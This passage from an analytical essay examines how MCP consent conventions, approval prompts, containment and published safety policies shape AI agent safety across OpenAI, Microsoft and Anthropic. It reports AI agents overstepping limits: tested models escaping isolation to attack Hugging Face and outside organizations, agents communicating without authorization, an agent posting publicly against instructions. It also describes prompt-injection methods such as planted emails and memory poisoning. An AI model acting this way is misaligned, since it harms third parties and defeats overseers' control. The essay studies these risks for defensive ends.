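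Microsoft shows a warning the first time a user selects one of these settings, and organizations can forbid permission levels they consider unsafe. But people using the program on their own can waive approval in a few clicks.

### The read-only label came from MCP

The strongest evidence that MCP shaped practice at OpenAI and Microsoft is that both use `readOnlyHint`, MCP's annotation for a tool that changes nothing. Neither company would have arrived at that name and meaning independently. ChatGPT uses the label to decide when to ask for the user's consent, and it treats a tool without the label as one that writes, which matches the specification's cautious default. OpenAI's documentation refers developers to MCP's explanation of the label. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the label too and also refers developers to MCP.

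OpenAI later extended the idea. Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) describes a new approval setting for MCP tools in Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex. OpenAI's developers merged the setting into the code on July 7, 2026. Previously, Codex could request approval for every call or only for those that a server had labeled as risky. Someone using a database connector therefore had to approve harmless searches or miss prompts for changes they wanted to check. In the new mode, Codex runs tools labeled read-only without a prompt and requests approval for the rest.

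The read-only label was easy to spread because, unlike most consent rules, it saves the host's users time. Companies can use it to remove the interruptions that protect users least, which gives them a commercial reason to adopt it whether or not they care about safety.

ChatGPT's default then gave server developers a reason to add the label. In Taylor's *Quick Fix*, a programmer recounts how ChatGPT listed his server's tools as write tools, although they only fetched articles from a website. He fixed this by adding annotations. MCP left annotations optional, but ChatGPT made it inconvenient to omit them, just as Chrome discouraged sites from running without HTTPS. In both cases the pressure came from the company that had the users rather than from the protocol's author.

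A dishonest developer has the same incentive as Taylor, because labeling a destructive tool as read-only stops the prompts. Microsoft's instructions for Copilot present the label as the way for plugin developers to change when Copilot asks. OpenAI cautions that annotations don't replace authorization or confirmation in the server itself.

Products also don't always behave as their documentation describes. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that was online by May 2026, developers complained that ChatGPT kept asking for approval to use tools they had correctly labeled read-only. Asking unnecessarily is safer than failing to ask when approval is needed, but it removes the reward for labeling tools honestly.

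### The habit of asking is older than MCP

Microsoft had Copilot ask users before it sent data to a plugin, according to what looks like an older version of its plugin instructions, which doesn't mention MCP. Users could choose to always allow a request that only retrieved something, but Copilot didn't offer that choice for requests that created, changed or deleted something. A user might therefore need to approve retrieving a list of reminders only once, but would need to approve adding a reminder every time.

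Copilot distinguished the two kinds of request by their HTTP method, such as GET for retrieving data or DELETE for removing it. Developers could override this with a flag, `x-openai-isConsequential`, whose name suggests that Microsoft borrowed it from OpenAI. In the later version of the instructions, MCP plugins use the same confirmation system, but developers mark exceptions with `readOnlyHint` instead of the OpenAI flag.

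The older version is undated, so it doesn't prove that the confirmation system came before MCP, but it does show that Microsoft could treat reading and writing differently without anything from Anthropic. In April 2026, Microsoft still had a version online that covered ordinary plugins and had much the same prompts.

A better test is whether a product requires user approval only for tools it reaches through MCP. Visual Studio Code applies its Manual permissions to file edits, terminal commands and web pages as well as MCP tools. Copilot requests approval for both MCP and non-MCP plugins. By default, Codex requests approval before it uses the internet or opens anything outside its working folder, even without an MCP server. This pattern fits a general company policy much better than a rule adopted with the protocol.

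The consent policy has clear precedents in earlier software. Phones ask before an app uses the camera, OAuth services show consent screens, and Windows has asked users to approve system changes since Vista. Engineers familiar with any of these would hardly need Anthropic's guidance to decide that an agent should ask before it deletes a file.

Microsoft's explanation of its Windows controls supports this reading. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company's guiding principle was "user control" and that agents' access to MCP servers would be off by default. Microsoft's May 2025 announcement lists the protocol's weaknesses, including that OAuth was optional and developers adopted it inconsistently, but doesn't cite the consent principles in MCP's specification. A Microsoft manager told TechSpective (2025) that individual apps couldn't easily provide consent and control without help from the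 operating system.

MCP influenced Microsoft, but partly by creating a risk that Microsoft wanted to contain. The missing citation isn't conclusive, because engineers don't cite everything they read, and those who implemented MCP had presumably seen its principles. Still, OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have asked for permission in most of the same places if Anthropic had never written those principles. But without a shared label, they would have found it harder to tell which tools needed permission.

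### Security features that Microsoft added itself

Microsoft's May 2025 plan would have moved part of the host's responsibility for consent into Windows. All messages between clients and servers would pass through a proxy in the operating system, and users would have to approve each pairing of a client with a tool. Windows itself could then block a host from using a tool the user had never approved for it, though users would not have to approve every call.

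Microsoft also planned to admit a server to the Windows registry of MCP servers only if it met five requirements. Developers would have to sign their code, give the server a verifiable identity, submit it for security testing, declare the privileges it needed and keep its tool definitions unchanged while it was running. The official MCP registry, by contrast, doesn't record tool definitions.

The preview included some of this. Origin found that the proxy identifies the program that wants to connect, checks whether policy and the user allow the connection, and stores the user's decisions in a database. The proxy rejects certain programs, such as Command Prompt, as clients. A server can run in containment only if it comes with a fixed description of its tools.

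Permission to open files is much broader, though. If a user gives one server access to the Documents folder, every other server used by the same host application can open it too. This falls short of the principle of least privilege that Microsoft set out in 2025. It isn't necessarily a retreat from the plan, which concerned tools rather than folders, and Microsoft may change the preview before release.

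Developers also don't have to register their servers with Windows, as Origin noted. A server without the required identity doesn't appear in the Windows registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Microsoft's requirements therefore bind only developers who want agents to find their servers through Windows, and the effect of those requirements depends on how many agents look for servers there.

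Microsoft planned a restriction for Windows that it has relaxed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. On Windows, it had proposed fixed tool definitions to prevent attacks through malicious tools. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, says that by July 2026 Copilot tools would be able to change at runtime without anyone republishing the agent, though administrators can audit them. Microsoft seems to have given more weight to developers' convenience in a product that businesses already used.

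It is harder to tell how much Microsoft changed MCP itself. In May 2025 the company said it was working with Anthropic and the MCP Steering Committee on security. Later revisions of the specification addressed several risks on Microsoft's list, including confused deputies in June and hidden commands in November. But Hanson had raised a related objection to the authorization design in January, and the maintainers could see many of the same problems themselves. Other large companies do write parts of the protocol. Amazon contributed Tasks, an extension for long-running work, though it isn't a security feature.

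The July 2026 revision makes it easier for any company to put a check outside the host, as Microsoft did in Windows. Requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the rest of the message. An employer could have its gateway hold every call to a payment tool until a person approved it, whichever company made the agent.

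## Which agent harms can consent conventions prevent?

Most of the OpenAI and Microsoft products that use MCP ask before an agent changes anything. Whether that makes people safer depends on how agents harm them. Four kinds of harm matter here:

- An application reaches an account or a tool that the user never agreed to connect.
- A tool that the user approved is malicious, or its operator alters it later.
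- An approved tool works as intended but brings in a prompt injection, text that someone planted to turn the agent against its user.
- Nobody attacks the agent and it stays within its permissions, but it does something that nobody intended.

Consent, authorization and containment can each prevent some of these harms. Containment limits what an agent can access or send, whatever it tries to do. For example, a company might run an agent on an isolated virtual machine or block it from sending data to unknown addresses.

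### Connections the user never approved

Consent and authorization work best here. Requests to connect a new application are rare, and users generally know whether they started one. In the attack on Maria's files, a proper consent page would have given her a good chance of noticing the attacker's application. Authorization then enforces her answer, because a server that checks for a valid token gives nothing to an application without one. Containment matters mainly when those checks fail. For instance, it can isolate a server installed by a hidden command from the rest of the computer.

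Developers still have to build the page properly, and most of the proxies Zhou and colleagues tested left out the address that would receive the sign-in code.

### Tools that are malicious or change later

Users decide whether to trust a tool before they see it work. Anthropic told NIST that the risk is greatest with tools hosted on someone else's servers, because the operator can change a tool after the user approves it and the agent can't detect the change. A tool on the user's own computer stays at a version she can inspect.

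Authorization limits the damage when a token works only at the server it was meant for. But a calendar tool needs access to the calendar, so a dishonest operator can use the token he already has to copy every appointment. Hosts could ask for consent again whenever a tool changes, but they would catch only visible changes, and an operator can replace a tool's code without changing its name or description. Containment protects the user's other files from a local tool, but it can't recall data the agent has already sent to a remote one.

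Someone has to check tools before users connect them. Anthropic calls this curation the main defense today and advises people to test any tool outside its reviewed directory in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before giving it access to real data. Adopting MCP doesn't give a rival access to Anthropic's reviewers.

### Prompt injection through an approved tool

Authorization does little to stop prompt injection, because the token is valid and the user chose the tool. Asking the user to approve each action can help. If a planted email tells the agent to forward ten messages to a stranger, the user may see the stranger's address and refuse.

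But she can refuse only what the host shows her. Many hosts let agents read without asking, and even fetching a web page can leak information through the request sent to whoever runs the page. An attack can also be delayed. Anthropic describes agents that save misleading text to their memory during routine work and act on it much later, when the action looks like ordinary reasoning from trusted information.

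A test from July 2026 suggests that the model can matter more than the approval step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, and none succeeded in Auto mode.

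Anthropic commissioned this test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. But the gap between the models is large even when neither has an approval step. A shared consent convention can't explain that gap, and training is a more likely cause.

Containment and narrower tools limit what a successful injection can do. An agent that pays bills, for example, doesn't need the ability to pay just anyone. If it can pay only existing suppliers, an attacker who takes control of it still can't send the money to himself.

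### When nothing malfunctions

In its NIST submission, Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to a company's human resources system but works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read every document it uses.

A careful user could have approved each step, since it is reasonable to let the agent open the budget or the shared folder. The harm comes from combining the documents, which no single prompt covers. Authorization misses it too, because it checks access to each document separately. The user may also be the wrong person to ask, since she might be glad to have the figures while her colleagues lose their privacy. Containment could have kept the agent from reading the offer letters, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem, and the agent may have needed that folder for other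 work.

Consent works better when the harm comes from one visible action. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". She means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Suppose 40 emails meet both and 3,000 meet at least one. A consent prompt would expose the mistake if it read "Delete 3,000 emails?" but not if it read "Allow the email tool?"

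It is also hard to tell what a user has already consented to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of auto mode's automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check let 17% of them through, but the true rate is uncertain because that is only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. An approval prompt would let the user say whether she had meant that, provided she read it.

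### Consent fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. The best recent figures come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, so they describe programmers better than office workers. The technology news site The Decoder reported the figures on experience from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

| Behavior in Claude Code | Figure | Source |
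|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Anthropic |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Anthropic |
| Users who have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands | 62% | Anthropic |
| Sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed | 25% | Anthropic |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | The Decoder |
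| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | The Decoder |

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so the approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless.

In one experiment, a research vendor working for Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

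The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the 13.6% may be too low. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had no more to lose at the start than at the end. Data from real use also support this pattern. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

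The experiment also gives a rough number for the formula in the argument's sixth premise, in which wider use can cancel out a gain in safety. Suppose every agent product asks for approval, and the prompts prevent 13.6% of the harm. Total harm then rises if the shared tooling increases agent use by more than about 16%. Dangerous commands aren't the same as harm, and users may do better when the prompts concern their own data. Still, if people mostly click through the prompts, agent use can grow very little before the added harm outweighs the harm prevented.

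Anthropic has largely dropped the convention of asking users before each action by default. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated approval as a preview in March, when Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and terminal command. On August 14, Anthropic made Auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

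Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask permission. Its evidence may still be right. If so, rivals that copied the older practice of asking each time have a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's own classifier, which doesn't come with MCP.

### Plans and questions instead of prompts

Supporters of consent conventions can reply that these figures are evidence against constant prompts, not against asking people at all. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people read them, though they may reject many because of taste rather than safety. A plan can also reveal a purpose that separate prompts hide. The plan "Use offer letters and budgets to estimate salaries" would alarm many users who would readily approve access to each document separately.

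The agent can also ask when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks. Asking whether the user meant "both" or "either" would have prevented the email mistake.

Plan review and clarifying questions could therefore replace some step-by-step prompts, and they handle misunderstandings better than those prompts do. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, and that plans help only if they are short enough to read. An agent that confidently misreads a request won't ask for clarification. A plan approved at the start also offers little protection if a web page hijacks the agent halfway through.

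Anthropic argues from the figures on interruptions that experienced users haven't reduced their oversight but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures could also reflect that users who no longer see prompts have to interrupt to say no. Either way, interrupting works only while somebody is watching, and Anthropic promotes Auto mode partly for tasks that run for hours.

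### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI delayed some training afterwards and called the incident a warning that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

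The evaluation organization METR sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without authorization and about 700 joined the attack. It describes agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it considers often unreliable, to analyze the records.

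OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, although the test instructions said it had none. One model kept going after it recognized that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

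No user-consent convention applied in any of these cases because the tests ran automatically, with no user whose approval the agents needed before acting. The companies were relying on containment, which failed. The people with the most reason to refuse worked at the outside organizations, and an MCP host has no way to ask for their consent.

The incidents don't show how often released products would behave this way. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A smaller case at OpenAI is closer to everyday use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts how an internal agent was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but posted work publicly on GitHub anyway.

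### If every rival adopted the conventions

If every company asked for permission wherever MCP's guidance recommends it, far fewer applications would reach accounts that their owners never meant to connect, because requests to connect an account are rare and clear and a server can enforce the answer. If hosts asked rarely enough that people kept reading the requests, users would also stop some altered tools and hijacked agents, mostly when the harm came from a single visible action such as a payment or a mass deletion. Consent would do little about an agent that infers salaries and nothing about one that breaks out of a test.

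The conventions therefore reduce harm from only part of agent risk, and nobody has measured how large that part is. When Anthropic wrote to NIST in March 2026, it drew its list of attacks from its own research rather than from observed incidents, and it called harm by an uncompromised agent "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. If that is right, the conventions for connecting and signing in, which a protocol can most easily make binding, do the least to prevent the most important kind of harm.

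A safety-focused lab could instead try to spread containment, for instance by making isolation the default in the software kits that developers use to build agents. This would limit the damage from more kinds of failure. But an MCP server can't detect whether the agent calling it runs in isolation, just as it can't detect whether a person clicked "yes", so a rival could remove the isolation and still connect. A rival that wants its model to resist hidden instructions, or to ask the user when it should, also has to train the model itself.

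## Do published guidelines or shipped products set industry norms more effectively?

A lab that wants its rivals to isolate their agents, or to ask for human approval, could publish advice on both without selling agents. Guidance takes little effort to write and puts few new agents into use. The case for building agent infrastructure therefore depends on whether products can influence norms in ways that guidance can't.

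### Advice that came before MCP

OpenAI published detailed advice on agents in December 2023, eleven months before Anthropic released MCP. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices:

- checking that an agent suits the task
- limiting its possible actions and requiring approval
- setting its default behavior
- making its activity legible to people
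- monitoring it automatically
- making its actions attributable to someone
- keeping the ability to interrupt it

In one example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the company running the agent could have required approval. The user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on what each party should do, so that after an accident people could tell who had fallen short. No protocol establishes that agreement, and most airlines and users will never read a specification.

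The paper was much less specific about what to build. It offered "building blocks" and listed questions to answer before codifying the practices.

The paper's influence on scholarship is easy to find. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which appeared a month later, cites it when defining an agent. There is less evidence that it influenced products. ChatGPT now asks before an agent changes anything, as the paper would recommend, but so do products from companies that had no part in writing it. MCP's `readOnlyHint` label made copying easy to recognize because it is an arbitrary detail. General advice contains few such details, so the paper could have had real influence that nobody can trace.

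OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, warned against "excessive agency" in its 2023 list of risks in applications built on language models, and recommended human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP's older guidance on websites gained force when the payment card industry's security standard, which merchants must meet to accept cards, named it as an example of what developers should follow. Agent guidance seems to lack a sponsor with similar power.

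More specific guidance could be written only after a product existed. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) more than 13 months after MCP was released. Seven of the 34 threats it lists arise from MCP's own design, so nobody could have listed those in 2023. Some of the harm had already happened by the time the paper came out. The paper cites a flaw in the work-management company Asana's AI features that may have exposed data across as many as 1,000 organizations in May 2025. The coalition worked with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers, but described its paper as "guidance, not implementation" and left example code for later.

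### NIST's agent work in late 2026

NIST has moved slowly on security controls for agents. In August 2025 it proposed controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents, as Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported. NIST planned to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year starting that October, and said organizations could use as many or as few of its suggestions as they liked. In January 2026 it released a discussion outline for predictive AI, not agents. The next update listed on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* came in October 2026 and announced a new name for the project, because a presidential order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

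Work on agent identity has gone further. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They listed MCP, then 14 months old, first among the standards to consider, and asked the public how much support the protocol had.

The proposal drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, hold only minimal and temporary access, involve people when the stakes rise, and leave a record it can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards don't fully meet all ten. It hasn't yet published its practice guide,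 and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

Government can publish guidance faster after an accident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) appeared on October 16, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights single-use infrastructure, minimal access and strict lists of permitted network addresses. A company can adopt these containment measures whatever protocol its agents use. The agencies also define a common term that companies can use to report incidents in which an agent acts outside its limits without instruction from its operator or an attacker.

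So far there are few signs that companies have built NIST's advice into products. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, April 2026) reported that the password company 1Password was designing an identity system for agents and had responded to NIST's proposal. The response shows engagement, but 1Password was already working on the system. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, predicted that NIST's guidance would become a de facto standard and advised companies to watch for effects on international procurement rules. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, a security executive called the government's efforts "barely starting".

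It is easier to see how earlier product work has influenced government advice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Fisher and Galluzzo, cites MCP's warning against using its question feature to collect sensitive information. It also points to approved "flight plans", which AI companies are developing so that users can review several of an agent's actions at once.

### How far did the Responsible Scaling Policy spread?

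Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the closest test of whether published guidelines set norms. Several rivals followed it with policies of their own. Under the original version, if a model reached a specified dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place or pause.

METR, which sells no models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, helped develop and pitch it. Anthropic was the first developer to try it, in September 2023.

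| Developer | Comparable policy | Published | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 17 |

METR has since counted twelve developers with such policies. The policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar "bones", according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*. All three companies watch for defined levels of dangerous capability, though they name them differently. The shared structure is specific enough to suggest a common source, but that source could be METR's proposal as easily as Anthropic's example.

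Steven Adler, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 paper on agents, objects that Meta took 17 months. He argues that any race to the top on safety is not very fast, and that the slowest developers may matter most. He wants to combine the race with minimum legal safety requirements.

A promise to governments is another likely explanation for Meta's timing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit. Naver, G42 and Cohere, all on METR's list, had made the same pledge. The Seoul pledge probably did more than Anthropic's example to get these later companies to publish frameworks, although governments might not have known what to ask for if nobody had written such a policy first.

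### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the original design. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have called for security against theft by governments, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. The prospect of a pause put pressure on staff to judge that a model hadn't crossed a threshold. He also thought at least some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so his account overlaps with Kaplan's. Critics answered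 that the promise to pause had been central to the policy and that people had relied on it.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with some outside review.

Karnofsky says the old policy changed behavior inside Anthropic and credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to help. He concludes that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He is judging his own employer, but his account is specific and he also criticizes other parts of the policy.

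The rewrite is a serious warning for labs that hope to set norms by publishing. Anthropic dropped the policy's most demanding promise when the company thought it might have to keep it. A binding rule in a widely used protocol is harder to abandon, because other companies' software would stop working with the software of a company that dropped the rule.

### From company policies to law

Lawmakers have adopted the RSP's format but not its commitment to pause. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes adopting a safety framework.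 Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

The watchdog group The Midas Project writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the resulting laws were built around the voluntary frameworks. It complains that the laws added penalties but left the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check their own compliance. California, for instance, lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

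Karnofsky accepts much of this description. He says that a substantial part of the most promising regulation is a requirement to have some policy like the RSP, and that no law has come close to requiring a pause or other ambitious safeguards. In his experience, requiring something developers already do is much easier than requiring something nobody does yet.

Imitation probably explains more of the early spread to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both published before any of these laws existed. Governments did more to extend the practice to reluctant companies and to make it last. Neither did much to spread the burdensome part. Karnofsky's observation also gives builders their best argument from this case, that a working consent system in a popular product would show legislators the practice is feasible. But a company can also show this by following a safety policy, and Anthropic didn't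 need to release agent tooling to write one.

### What running code adds

MCP offers the clearest comparison between a written specification and shipped code. Where the official software kits left out checks that the specification required, the live servers that Sun and colleagues tested also lacked them. If omissions spread this reliably, a kit with good defaults should be able to spread protections too.

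NIST similarly expects ordinary users to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. Guidance can recommend such a method, but users can't adopt it until someone builds it.

The organization that maintains a kit for agents doesn't have to sell agents. A non-profit could do it, much as Let's Encrypt spread secure defaults with free software and certificates. But a commercial lab also brings an audience. Anthropic released MCP with a working host, Claude Desktop, so developers who built a server could use it there immediately. Without a popular host, a kit might have had few users even if its defaults were excellent.

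Products also produce evidence, but some of it can be gathered without a commercial launch. Consent fatigue could be predicted without an agent. NIST warns about it by comparing it with an older attack, in which criminals send a user login prompts until she approves one to make them stop. Measuring the problem required a working agent, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers could have used an unreleased one. Only real customers could show how people's use of automatic approval changes with experience. Other companies can learn from these figures because Anthropic published them as well as shipping the product.

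A popular product can also give its maker a role in writing standards, as MCP's place at the top of NIST's list and Anthropic's work with the Coalition for Secure AI suggest. But METR, without a product of its own, helped shape the safety policies of twelve developers. Jared Hanson, an outside reviewer, argued for a division of roles in MCP's authorization system that the maintainers later adopted. Building a product gives a lab more influence over the agenda, though outsiders can still change the rules with good arguments.

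### The routes compared

| Route | Reach | Speed | Precision | Enforceability | Added acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Any company, user or regulator | Three months for NIST's incident practices; years for its agent controls | Often vague about what needs approval | None until a contract or law adopts it | Usually small |
| Company safety policy | Twelve developers on METR's count | 3 to 17 months for the main rivals | Can set exact thresholds | Embarrassment, then law; the author can rewrite it | Little |
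| Open protocol and kits | More than 10,000 public servers in about a year | OpenAI and Microsoft within seven months | Exact about messages, vague about approval | Strict only where the connection would fail | Potentially large |
| Finished agent | Its own users | As fast as the maker can update it | Exact about what the user sees | Full control at home, none over rivals | Grows with sales |

MCP's clearest advantage is speed, but the part that spread quickly was the ability to connect. On the central question of consent, MCP is hardly more precise than OpenAI's 2023 paper, since neither specifies exactly which actions need a person's approval.

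Published guidance has the advantage of accelerating agent adoption less than shipped products do, though it can still accelerate it. Booth and colleagues put "accelerating the adoption" in their title, and NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists wide adoption of agents among its aims. Good guidance can make a cautious company willing to deploy agents for the first time, but it doesn't provide a ready-made connection to the company's email, as an MCP server does.

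The better route therefore depends on the norm. If products from different companies have to match, as with a label for read-only tools, somebody has to ship a common format, and a document alone is unlikely to be enough. Isolation during tests and incident reporting don't need matching software, so a lab can achieve almost as much on those norms by publishing its methods and supporting a law as by building infrastructure.

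### Building without a full launch

A lab can also combine the two routes. Booth and colleagues plan to build example systems from commercial products in NCCoE's laboratory and publish the details. This would give companies something to copy without making NIST a seller of agents. But NIST would have to wait until companies had products to use, so this kind of reference implementation is better at spreading existing solutions than at finding new ones.

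A safety-focused lab could do the same thing earlier. It could release a kit in which isolation is on and destructive tools need approval, along with tests that any developer can run. It would leave commercial agents to others. Rivals might trust the kit more if its author didn't compete with them, but they would have less reason to use it, since no popular product would depend on it.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude in Chrome, its browsing agent, was another mixture. The trial began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, and others joined a waiting list. Anthropic blocked some risky kinds of sites, including financial services, and had the agent ask for permission before actions such as purchases.

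Anthropic had already run 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. That improvement came before the release, so it isn't evidence that a lab needs customers to make an agent safer. Anthropic ran the trial because its own tests couldn't reproduce everything people meet on the web.

The small number of users limited the damage while Anthropic looked for weaknesses it had missed. If each user faced one such attack during the trial, a success rate of 11.2% would mean 112 successful attacks among 1,000 users and 112,000 among a million. The smaller group could still reveal many of the same weaknesses, though it would probably miss rare ones.

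A limited release doesn't spread a convention by itself, because other companies can't build on it. They learn from it only if the lab publishes the lessons or puts them into a kit. But a limited release does let a lab test infrastructure, as Microsoft did when it offered MCP support in Windows to a few developers before a wider preview. Anthropic could have tried MCP with a group of partners until it had settled basic rules such as showing users a command before running it. The risk was that a rival would release a more permissive protocol in the meantime and attract the developers. That risk is the strongest reason for an early open release, but how much it matters depends on how strong the evidence is that such a rival was close.

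## Is the norm-setting argument a rationalization of commercial acceleration?

A safety-focused lab that fears a more permissive rival has a reason to release its agent protocol early. A company that only wants to sell more AI has the same reason to hurry and could give the same explanation. Some of Anthropic's critics therefore suspect that its talk of setting norms rationalizes an ordinary business decision.

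The suspicion combines three charges: that Anthropic's motive is commercial, that its argument would justify almost any profitable launch, and that faster adoption of agents reduces safety more than the norms improve it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company's motive doesn't determine whether its product makes people safer.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, a pace of about $2.3 billion a year. Later figures are mostly "run rates", which scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. By October 31 it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion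 Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

Run rates are Anthropic's own measure, and Futurum Group cautions that the company's accounting makes its headline figures look larger than those of some competitors. But the latest run rate is roughly in line with Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion annualized.

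The share that comes from coding agents is harder to establish. Futurum Group credits the growth in early 2026 mainly to business customers and Claude Code, without dividing it between them. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's enterprise product who don't write code average under $75 a month. That suggests programmers account for much of the heavy use, but it doesn't give a percentage.

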